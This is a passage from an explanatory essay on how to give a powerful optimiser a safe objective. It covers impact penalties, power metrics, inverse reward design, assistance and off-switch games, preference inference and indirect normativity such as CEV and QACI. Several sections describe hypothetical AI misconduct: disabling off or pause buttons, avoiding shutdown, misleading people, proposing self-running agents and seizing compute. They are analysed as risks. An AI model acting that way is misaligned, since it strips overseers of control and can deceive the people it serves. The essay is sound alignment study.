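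Such rules are harder to write than they look, because a rule that avoids one kind of extreme can cause another. Suppose an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. If its rule each day is to keep today's harvest as small as possible, it will pick none for four days, two on the fifth and six on each of the last two. If its rule is to leave as little as possible for later, it will pick six on each of the first two days.

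An aspiration also doesn't make the measures any more accurate. If the wisher aims for an average mood rating of exactly 5, a program that always enters a 5 meets the target. Removing the reward for going beyond the target helps when extreme scores are the danger, but it doesn't prevent the optimiser from reaching an ordinary score through shortcuts like this one.

### Penalising side effects

She could keep the maximiser and subtract points for disturbing everything else. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this without a list of things to leave alone. The designer picks some unrelated goals, and the machine estimates how well it could pursue each of them after a given action and after doing nothing. The adjusted score is

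S − λ × (total change in its ability to pursue the other goals)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a robot can take a short route that scores 10 but breaks a vase, changing its abilities by 4 in total, or a long route that scores 8 and changes them by 0.5. With λ at 1, the short route gets 6 and the long route 7.5, so the vase survives. With λ at 0.1, the short route wins by 9.6 to 7.95. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the robot from accumulating power it doesn't need.

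Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that this method measures what the agent's actions rule out from the agent's own perspective, not what people can do. A robot could leave its own options unchanged while removing some of the wisher's. The wisher could calculate the penalty from her own abilities instead, but then a cure for her migraines would count against a plan, because it would let her do many things she can't do now.

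It is also hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean over fifty years. If it means that she carries on as she is, almost any important decision will eventually lead to a very different life, and a large penalty would rule out both marriage and bankruptcy. The method suits a short errand, where most of the world should stay as it was, but people who ask for a better life usually want quite a lot to change.

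### Scoring what a person could do

Another option is to score how much the person is able to do and leave her to decide what to do with it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define such a score. A goal, in their sense, is any set of situations that a person might want to bring about, such as living by the sea. For each possible goal g, the machine estimates v(g), the chance that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her mistakes and for other people's behaviour. With their preferred settings, her power in bits is

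W = log₂ (the sum of v(g)² over all her possible goals)

Someone who can be sure of achieving whichever of eight goals she picks has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Because the chances are squared, reliable choices score higher. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, since each outcome has a chance of a half, which squares to ¼.

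The machine needs no description of what she wants, so she doesn't need a complete ranking of lives, and changing her mind does no damage. The score also covers other people, because the machine adds up 2^(−W) for everyone affected and tries to keep the total low. A person with 0 bits adds 1 to the total, a person with 1 bit adds 0.5, and a very powerful person adds almost nothing. Taking away someone's last choice between two things therefore raises the total by 0.5, but any amount of extra power for one other person with 1 bit lowers it by less than 0.5.

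The optimiser could make up for this loss by benefiting two people, however, because raising both from 1 bit to enormous power lowers the total by almost 1. The 2026 paper multiplies W by an adjustable number ξ, which is 1 in this example. With ξ at 10, no gain to 1,023 other people who start with 1 bit each would be enough to offset the loss.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated world with one robot and one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their calculations also predict that a machine with this score would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more options. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time, the machine would usually ask for one confirmation before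 it acted, which in that model raises the person's effective chance of getting what she wants from about 89% to 96%.

They don't want the machine to maximise this score fully, because the score almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a maximiser could drive those to terrible levels. Their machine is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. In the simulation, an action with half the expected disempowerment of another was 32 (2⁵) times as likely to be chosen. The wisher's box has no such setting, so if she submitted W as her score, the box would maximise it fully, which they advise against.

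Heitzig and Potham describe several ways their machine might misbehave. It might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make cooperation harder. It would probably disable a button that destroyed it, since people can do less without its help, and it might also disable a pause button if the machine were useful enough. It could gain more power than the people it served, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. If its training produced a "convenient" world model that overestimated people's judgement, it would credit them with power they didn't have. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach. A test with one person and one door is little evidence about how it would work in a city.

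The score also depends on how someone divides the goals. If every flavour of ice cream counts as a separate goal, a shop with 1,024 flavours offers 10 bits of power, while the choice whether to have a child offers 1 bit. A box that maximised W could therefore fill the wisher's life with trivial choices. Even with a sensible list of goals, the score counts what she is able to do, whether or not she does it. Marrying, settling somewhere and bringing up children all close off other options, so a plan that kept every option open until she died might score higher than one in which she used them.

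### Many small questions

*Asking Precise Questions* considers whether people with unlimited access to the box could use its answers to questions they can already state to formalise the ones they can't. The short program that predicts the wisher's diaries could be a first step. Suppose the diaries cover five years of sleep, meals, work and migraines. She gives the box the first four years, asks for a program that predicts the migraines from everything else, and tests it on the fifth year. If the program works and seems to depend mostly on irregular sleep, she can ask which sleep schedule, among those compatible with her job, has the fewest predicted migraines. She tries that schedule for two months. She then has a tested description of one part of her life, which she can use in later questions about work or travel.

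At each step she checks the answer against something the search didn't use. The check protects her less if she also uses it to choose between answers. If she asks for 1,000 programs and keeps the one that does best on the fifth year, she has made the fifth year part of the search, and she needs a sixth year for the test.

Mathematical proofs are safer still because, unlike a lifetime plan, they can be checked in full. A proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines, so a bad answer can pass only if there is a mistake in the checker or in the statement of the theorem. However hard the box searches, a proof that passes a sound checker is correct. The worst likely outcome for the wisher is a correct proof that she can't understand, which she can throw away.

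A proof is also safe because people can check it without acting on it. Some other requests have checkable results but require action to produce them. Anyone can count paperclips, but a request for "a lot of paperclips by tomorrow" doesn't limit how the optimiser gets them.

Suppose someone puts that request to a language model that only answers questions and has no aims of its own. It first suggests buying paperclips online. Asked for something more creative, it replies with a short program that prompts the same model for a list of strategies, has it write code for each one and runs the code. If the user ran the program, it might crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. If the model were capable enough, the program might also improve itself and pursue paperclips far beyond what the user intended.

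The model in this story proposes an agent because agents are an effective way to get things done, and it has learned to give effective answers. It has no goal of escaping or becoming an agent. If the user forbids it to propose running itself, it can suggest running a different model. If the user allows only advice about a paperclip factory, the best advice may involve machinery that is itself dangerous. The danger comes from how effective the answers are, so restricting the machine to answering questions doesn't remove it.

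The story is an argument about what a very strong search would find, and it doesn't show that any existing model would behave this way. The user in the story is safe as long as he reads the program and decides not to run it. But the story gives the wisher a reason to consider both what an answer would have her do and whether she can check the result. For example, a plan to double her income by Christmas might involve starting another optimiser, which a sleep schedule can't do.

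### Do the answers add up?

Participants in the original thread disagreed about how much good such questions could do. One listed practical problems the box could help with, such as predicting how proteins fold and modelling the hot gas in a fusion reactor. Another accepted these would be useful but said they "don't add up" to saving the world, because more powerful technology also makes irreversible mistakes easier. A third pointed out that if the box did a million years of human work in a minute, people could expect from it whatever they would expect from a million years of progress. That reply doesn't address the worry about mistakes, which would also come faster.

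A person has a smaller version of this problem. The wisher might ask separately for the best sleep schedule, exercise programme and way to learn Portuguese, and get a tested answer to each. If eight such answers each require three hours a day, they fill all 24. She could add a time limit to each question, but then she would have to decide how many hours each part of her life deserves. She also couldn't learn from these answers whether to leave her job or whether she still wants to live in Lisbon.

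She can keep making those decisions herself, with better information about the consequences. That may be enough for someone who wanted help with migraines and money. It is less than she originally wished for, which was for the box to weigh the parts of her life against one another. For that, she would still need a score for her life as a whole, and one that came from somewhere other than her own list of measures.

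## Can the score be learned, left uncertain, or defined by one's own considered judgement?

The wisher could give the machine evidence and let it infer the rest, instead of listing everything she values. The evidence might be a rough score, a record of her choices, or her answers to the machine's questions. She could also define the score as whatever she would conclude if she thought about her life for long enough under good conditions. Both approaches replace the list with a rule for deriving the score from her, and a bad rule can do as much damage as a bad list.

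### Treating the score as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a score that rewards this. She never thinks about lava, so her score doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives through lava when that is the shortest way.

Their remedy is to interpret Alice's score according to the places she had in mind when she wrote it. On a map with only grass and dirt, a score that penalised lava would have produced the same routes as hers. Her choice of score is therefore no evidence about whether lava is good, bad or harmless, and the robot should be unsure. People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone tells you that some of the apples are red, you infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

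In the formal version, the chance that a person with true value V writes the score S is proportional to

e^(β × the value, on V, of what a machine following S would do in the situations she had in mind)

where β is how good the machine thinks she is at writing scores. Bayes' rule then turns these chances, together with the machine's starting beliefs, into a probability for each possible V. With β at 0, her score tells the machine nothing. With a high β, the machine practically rules out any V that another score would have served noticeably better in those situations.

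The wisher's equivalent of lava is a life unlike any she considered, such as one in which she can edit her own memories. Suppose her score gives memory editing a weight of 0 because she never thought of it. The machine might then treat −10, 0 and +10 as equally likely weights.

| Plan | Value if the weight is −10 | If it is 0 | If it is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
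| Life with memory editing | −1 | 9 | 19 | 9 | −1 |

An uncertain machine that maximises the average still chooses memory editing, as it would if it took her score literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which here is the ordinary life.

The worst case depends on where someone puts the zero. If the machine scores each plan by how much better it is than the life with memory editing, that life gets 0 whatever the weight, while the ordinary life gets 8, −2 or −12. The ordinary life's worst case is now lower, at −12, so the machine chooses memory editing, although neither life has changed. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring plans against typical behaviour on the original map. The wisher would measure them against the ordinary lives she had in mind.

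In simulations, the cautious robot drove onto lava less often than one that took the score literally. When one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass, the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified instead of relying on either one alone. Every method did worse when a program first labelled the ground using only the categories grass, dirt and target, partly because the program could label lava as the target.

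The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. An untried cure for the wisher's migraines is as unfamiliar as memory editing, so the robot might reject both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), in restating the method, makes clear that the machine also has to know which other scores she might have written. If she leaves friendship out of her score after considering it, she probably doesn't value it much, but the omission means very little if friendship never occurred to her.

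### When it pays to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential. In 2016 he, Stuart Russell and others had already proposed what researchers now call an assistance game. The machine and the person share a goal, V, but only the person knows what it is. The machine learns about V from what she says and does, so it can gain by asking her, watching her, or letting her stop it.

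Suppose the machine is unsure whether the wisher thrives on new places or depends on having old friends nearby. Moving to Lisbon is worth 10 if she thrives on new places and −20 if she depends on old friends, while staying at home is worth 0 either way. The machine gives an 80% probability to her thriving on new places.

- Moving without asking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Asking, then moving only if she thrives on new places: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

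The question is worth 4, so the machine should ask it unless the drawbacks of asking outweigh that. If the machine were 99% sure about new places, moving at once would be worth 9.7 and asking first 9.9, so the question would be worth only 0.2. A confident machine has little reason to ask, even if its confidence is unjustified.

Her answers also have to be reliable. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, the question is worth 4 − 12e, which reaches zero when e is one third. If the machine estimates that e is between one third and two thirds, it does best to send her to Lisbon whatever she says. Above two thirds, it does best to do the opposite of what she says. Similarly, the machine defers to her objections, or to her use of an off switch, only while it treats them as good evidence.

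An assistance game could work without a long conversation. The wisher has only one question, but the box could return a conditional plan that begins by asking her about Lisbon. If S averages over both hypotheses, that plan scores 8 and the plan that moves her without asking scores 4, so the box would include the question. Swaying her answer would not raise the score, because a misleading answer makes the rest of the plan worse. This holds only if V stays fixed, and the plan may change what she wants. She would still have to write the hypotheses, their probabilities and a model of how her answers depend on V.

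She might also have to answer a great many questions. In one earlier example based on Marklund and colleagues' formula, the score needed 4 million bits of information about V. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so if she answered one question every ten seconds for eight hours a day, she would need nearly four years. She might need to answer far fewer if the machine started with a lot of information about people in general.

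Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues showed in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that a machine can play a fairly large assistance game. Their assistant helped people build structures in the video game Minecraft without being told the design, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. People needed fewer actions to finish with its help. But each of them had a definite design to build and could see at once when the assistant misplaced a block, whereas someone who makes a bad career decision may not find out for years.

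In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber and colleagues proved that a machine that knows more than the person it helps sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal. The machine may know that she lacks information relevant to her decision. Staying on helps her if the machine is right about V, but if it is wrong, she loses her chance to stop it.

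### Mistakes or preferences?

The wisher could let the machine learn from years of her behaviour instead of asking her questions. But people make mistakes, and a machine that treats every mistake as a preference will help her make more of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a machine can't tell mistakes from preferences using behaviour alone.

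They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which represents how she turns wants into actions, biases included. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

Suppose the wisher eats cake every evening. Several pairs of R and p could explain this.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
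| Cake more than good health | Rationally |
| Good health more than cake | Reasonably well, except when tempted |
| Nothing at all | By following a fixed set of habits |
| Never to eat cake | By always picking the worst option for herself |

With the right details, each explanation predicts everything she would ever do. For any R, some planner produces π, since a planner can ignore R. Observing her for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the machine can predict her perfectly.

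When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, but here that favours the wrong ones. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce π, and "she follows π and wants nothing" contains hardly anything else. A realistic account must also specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The usual simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the realistic account is 1,000 bits longer, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely.

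Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour also doesn't rule out the opposite of what they want. Someone who uses planner p to pursue R behaves exactly like someone who wants the reverse of R but uses p to pursue the opposite of what they want. The two explanations are almost equally simple, because they differ by little more than a pair of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are about as short as any can be, and argued informally that realistic ones are longer. They also pointed out that people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. People can do this because they share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour alone, such as that a calm decision reveals more than one made in a temper. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and hoped that a few of them, with enough data, would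 be sufficient. Inverse reward design relies on one such assumption, that people write scores that work well in the situations they have in mind.

A machine could learn common assumptions of this kind from what people write about one another. That would probably be enough in the case of the cake, since most people would recognise a regretted habit. It would help less with the mathematician who wants to spend her life counting blades of grass, because people disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

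### When the truth is not on the list

Both hypotheses about Lisbon leave out the wisher's mother, who is ill and depends on her. Suppose this makes the move really worth −100. The wisher says truthfully that she thrives on new places, which leaves the machine with only the hypothesis on which the move is worth 10. If she then objects to the move, the machine can only conclude that she is confused, because Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on the list and never adds a new one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a machine with the wrong model of someone's goals can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

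It may be hard to tell from a list of candidate scores that the right one is missing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that detects terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and considers only scores that add these up with fixed weights. There are infinitely many such scores, but probably none that ranks target, dirt, grass and lava as Alice would.

The wisher could add a hypothesis that her true value is something else. The machine would then have a reason to stop if she protested in a way that no other hypothesis predicts. This is useful when the machine carries out a plan while she watches, but it doesn't help the box choose a plan, because "something else" gives no plan a value. If the box instead maximises the lowest of several scores, it will still favour plans that all of them overrate, and if one score leaves out the mother, the others may too.

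### What she would want if she knew more

Indirect specification covers goods that nobody thought to list. *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the paper's author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. If the wisher would remember her mother on reflection, her mother counts, even though the definition never mentions her. Most of the difficulty is in specifying the idealised process.

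Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, described one such process. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B. The proposal was for humanity as a whole, and "coherent" refers to wishes on which people's volitions agree. For one person, the process would work out what she would want if several things were different:

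- She knew more. The process corrects her factual mistakes, such as which box holds the diamond.
- She thought faster. She might see a simpler way to get what she wants, or a problem she had missed.
- She were more the person she wishes she were. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous, but really he hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include the murder.
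- She had grown up further in the company of others. Otherwise the process might predict what she would become alone in a padded cell.

She also has a say in the process, including which of her desires it should take into account.

Yudkowsky identified three warning signs. Spread means the process could lead to several different conclusions. Muddle means her wishes conflict, like those of someone who would refuse a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to her present self. He wanted all three to weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". If her distant future self would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons she can't understand now, the machine shouldn't fill her life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If there is too much spread and muddle, an early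 version of the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

This describes an aim, not a program the wisher could submit. Yudkowsky called the central step "something complicated" and thought nobody could write it by ordinary programming.

In *Alignment*, a LessWrong post, Oleg Trott suggested leaving that step to a language model by telling it to do what a chosen person would have wanted after careful thought. One reader objected that a model trained only to predict text would continue the prompt as an internet page might. Given the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", for instance, it should produce fiction, because no real prompt factory has published its notes. The objection is weaker for models trained to follow instructions. Even with such a model, the wisher would get the model's guess about her conclusions, and the box would search for plans that this guess rated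 too highly.

### A person and an unlimited computer

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define the reflection mathematically. The construction has five steps:

1. Someone records a person's brain in detail. H is a program that models that brain, found by searching for one that explains the recordings.
2. T is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. H can type instructions into it and read the results.
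3. H uses T to think. He would probably start by creating a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps from copies of himself or simulations of whole societies.
4. When he is ready, H outputs a number, U.
5. The AI takes the actions that it expects to make U as large as possible.

U is a mathematical quantity, like the trillionth digit of pi, and the AI reasons about its likely value without anyone ever running this process. H can make U depend on the AI's conduct by using T to simulate our world with the AI in it, then giving a high number if the AI behaves well. A simpler version, in which H is a model of the wisher that rates each plan, would be enough for her box. She would have to limit the length of the deliberation to guarantee that the scoring program finishes.

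Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a summary discussed at length on LessWrong, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition lets critics state their objections precisely.

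### Replaying a moment with a different question

QACI, which *the QACI alignment plan* expands as "question-answer counterfactual interval", avoids scanning anyone's brain. It finds the person by means of a file:

1. The wisher saves a file of unpredictable data, which serves as the question. Some time later, perhaps a day, she saves another file as the answer.
2. A mathematical expression considers a vast range of possible worlds, each computed forwards from a simple beginning, and looks for those that contain the two files.
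3. A function splits each of these worlds into the question file and everything else.
4. It replaces the file with a different question, such as "How should the machine score life plans?", and the world runs on from that moment.
5. Whatever now appears in place of the answer file counts as her answer.

A day is too short to work out what makes a life good. But her answer could be a new question and her notes so far, which would start another copy of the same day. A long chain of these days could then amount to a long deliberation.

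Leake, who developed QACI at the research group Orthogonal, wanted the final answer to be a function that scores the machine's possible actions. The machine returns one action and halts, much like the wisher's box. The scoring function takes no input from the machine, so the machine can't influence the result. But the machine has no other reason to leave the world around it alone, and Leake accepts that it would take over that world for computing power if it could. The plan therefore depends on sealing the machine off so that it can affect the world only through its answer.

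### Has the definition found the right person?

Both constructions can pick out the wrong thing. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already noted that the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, which does not describe the person separately. If someone with far greater resources is simulating the person, the shortest program may describe the simulator instead. H could then be a stranger who decides both what the recordings show and what counts as a good life.

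With QACI, copies of the question file are a bigger problem than accidental matches. Suppose the file contains 1,000 random bits, and a world has 10¹²⁰ places where such a string might appear. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible strings, so the chance of an accidental match is less than one in 10¹⁸⁰. But her laptop makes backups, and replacing the file in a backup that nobody reads would not change what she does. According to *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, the function that splits up the worlds would return garbage in the great majority of cases. The hope is that the cases where it works will agree strongly enough to outweigh the rest.

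Even when the definition finds the right person, a simulated wisher with the same selfish desires might want a good life for the simulation instead of for the original wisher. One commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* raised this as a difficulty for indirect specification in general. The wisher could tell the simulation to judge the life of the woman who submitted the request, but after a thousand years of thought that woman might seem like a distant ancestor. The simulation's generosity towards her might be enough, though the wisher had self-interest in mind.

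### A thousand years of thought

Another commenter imagined being locked in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the simulated person in his proposal could make their surroundings extremely pleasant. The commenter pointed out that someone with unlimited power over their surroundings might instead begin by simulating an attractive companion and never get back to the question.

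Slow changes are harder to guard against. If each day of deliberation carries a one-in-100,000 chance of a lasting change in values that the wisher would reject today, her chance of getting through a thousand years (about 365,000 days) without one is under 3%. With a one-in-a-million chance each day, it is about 69%. These figures rest on the assumption that someone can tell corruption from learning, but views that would shock her present self could result from either.

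QACI limits one form of drift, because each day begins with the same woman in the same state. Only her notes carry over, so she can't become bored or bitter over centuries. But mistakes in the notes carry over too, and if she writes down a persuasive false argument one day, it will still be in the notes on every later day.

### Would she reach the same answer twice?

Somebody must also choose the procedure for idealising the wisher's judgement. A devout woman might want to reflect with her priest, while her sister might prefer a year alone with books of philosophy. Each could end up approving of the procedure she followed. Letting the wisher choose respects her wishes, but she has to choose before the reflection that is meant to improve her judgement.

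A long comment under *Alignment* lists objections of this kind. The order in which someone hears arguments, or her mood at the time, may affect which ones she trusts. There is also no standard way to make a person cleverer, so whoever designs the process must decide which changes to make. If small differences at the start lead to different values at the end, "what she would want on reflection" doesn't refer to any one thing.

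One reply in the thread is that it needn't, because people would love many possible futures compared with the lives they lead now, and a process that picked any of these would be a great success. Another participant guessed that reflection is fairly stable up to a point, such as a mind twice as clever thinking for ten times as long, but may have no definite limit as the resources grow without end. He suggested stopping at a moderate amount of reflection. Both replies seem reasonable, though neither participant had a way to test them.

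The wisher could build some protection into S by running 100 deliberations from different starting points. Suppose 80 of them rate the move to Lisbon at 10 and the other 20 rate it at −20. The numbers are the same as in the assistance game, but here there may be no correct rating for a question to reveal, because all 100 are equally her. If S takes the lowest rating, Lisbon loses to any plan that all of them find tolerable. This is a form of the unanimous rule, but the box can't add voters because she fixes the 100 starting points before the search begins.

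If the simulated people read each plan before rating it, the box will still favour plans whose wording wins them over, and a thousand years of wisdom may not protect them against the most persuasive text in an enormous set. They would be safer writing a scoring program without seeing the plans. But then they would have to write a score that stays accurate when the box maximises it, which is the wisher's original task. They would have far more time than the wisher, and would at least know about the danger.

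### Can anyone work out the answer?

An unbounded optimiser could run these definitions, provided that somebody limited the length of the deliberation. A million Einsteins working for a century could not, so they would have to estimate the result. Leake argues that this is more feasible than it sounds. Nobody can compute the history of the universe so far, but you can judge whether a friend is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle.

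A commenter on Christiano's proposal showed why a precise definition may still be useless in practice. Suppose the definition of H contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that is easy to compute from the recordings but infeasible to reverse. H could still be defined by trying every possible recording until one matched the code. Mathematically, H would be the same person as before, but a real machine could learn nothing about him from this definition, not even that he disapproves of torture. The raw recordings might be almost as uninformative to a machine that couldn't yet build a working model of a brain.

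Christiano suggested in his original essay that the machine could use the models that people have of one another, or simply ask. The commenter doubted that asking would work, since nobody has defined "torture" in terms that the machine could connect to its goal. This is less of an obstacle for today's language models, which can discuss torture sensibly, but they would still have to recognise that the mathematical definition referred to a person.

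*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a more modest approximation. A program answers questions on someone's behalf by predicting what she would say. Each time, there is a 1% chance that it asks her instead, and the predictor can't tell in advance when it will. Suppose assessing a life plan breaks down into 100,000 smaller questions. She would answer about 1,000 of them, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. The box can't consult her during its search, so she would have to answer a sample beforehand and submit a predictor trained on her answers.

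Random checks work well for common questions. If a certain kind of question makes up only one in a million, she would see it about once in every hundred million questions. Questions about editing her memories, or about spreading her life across several bodies, might be that rare among the plans she sampled but very common among the plans the box scores highest.
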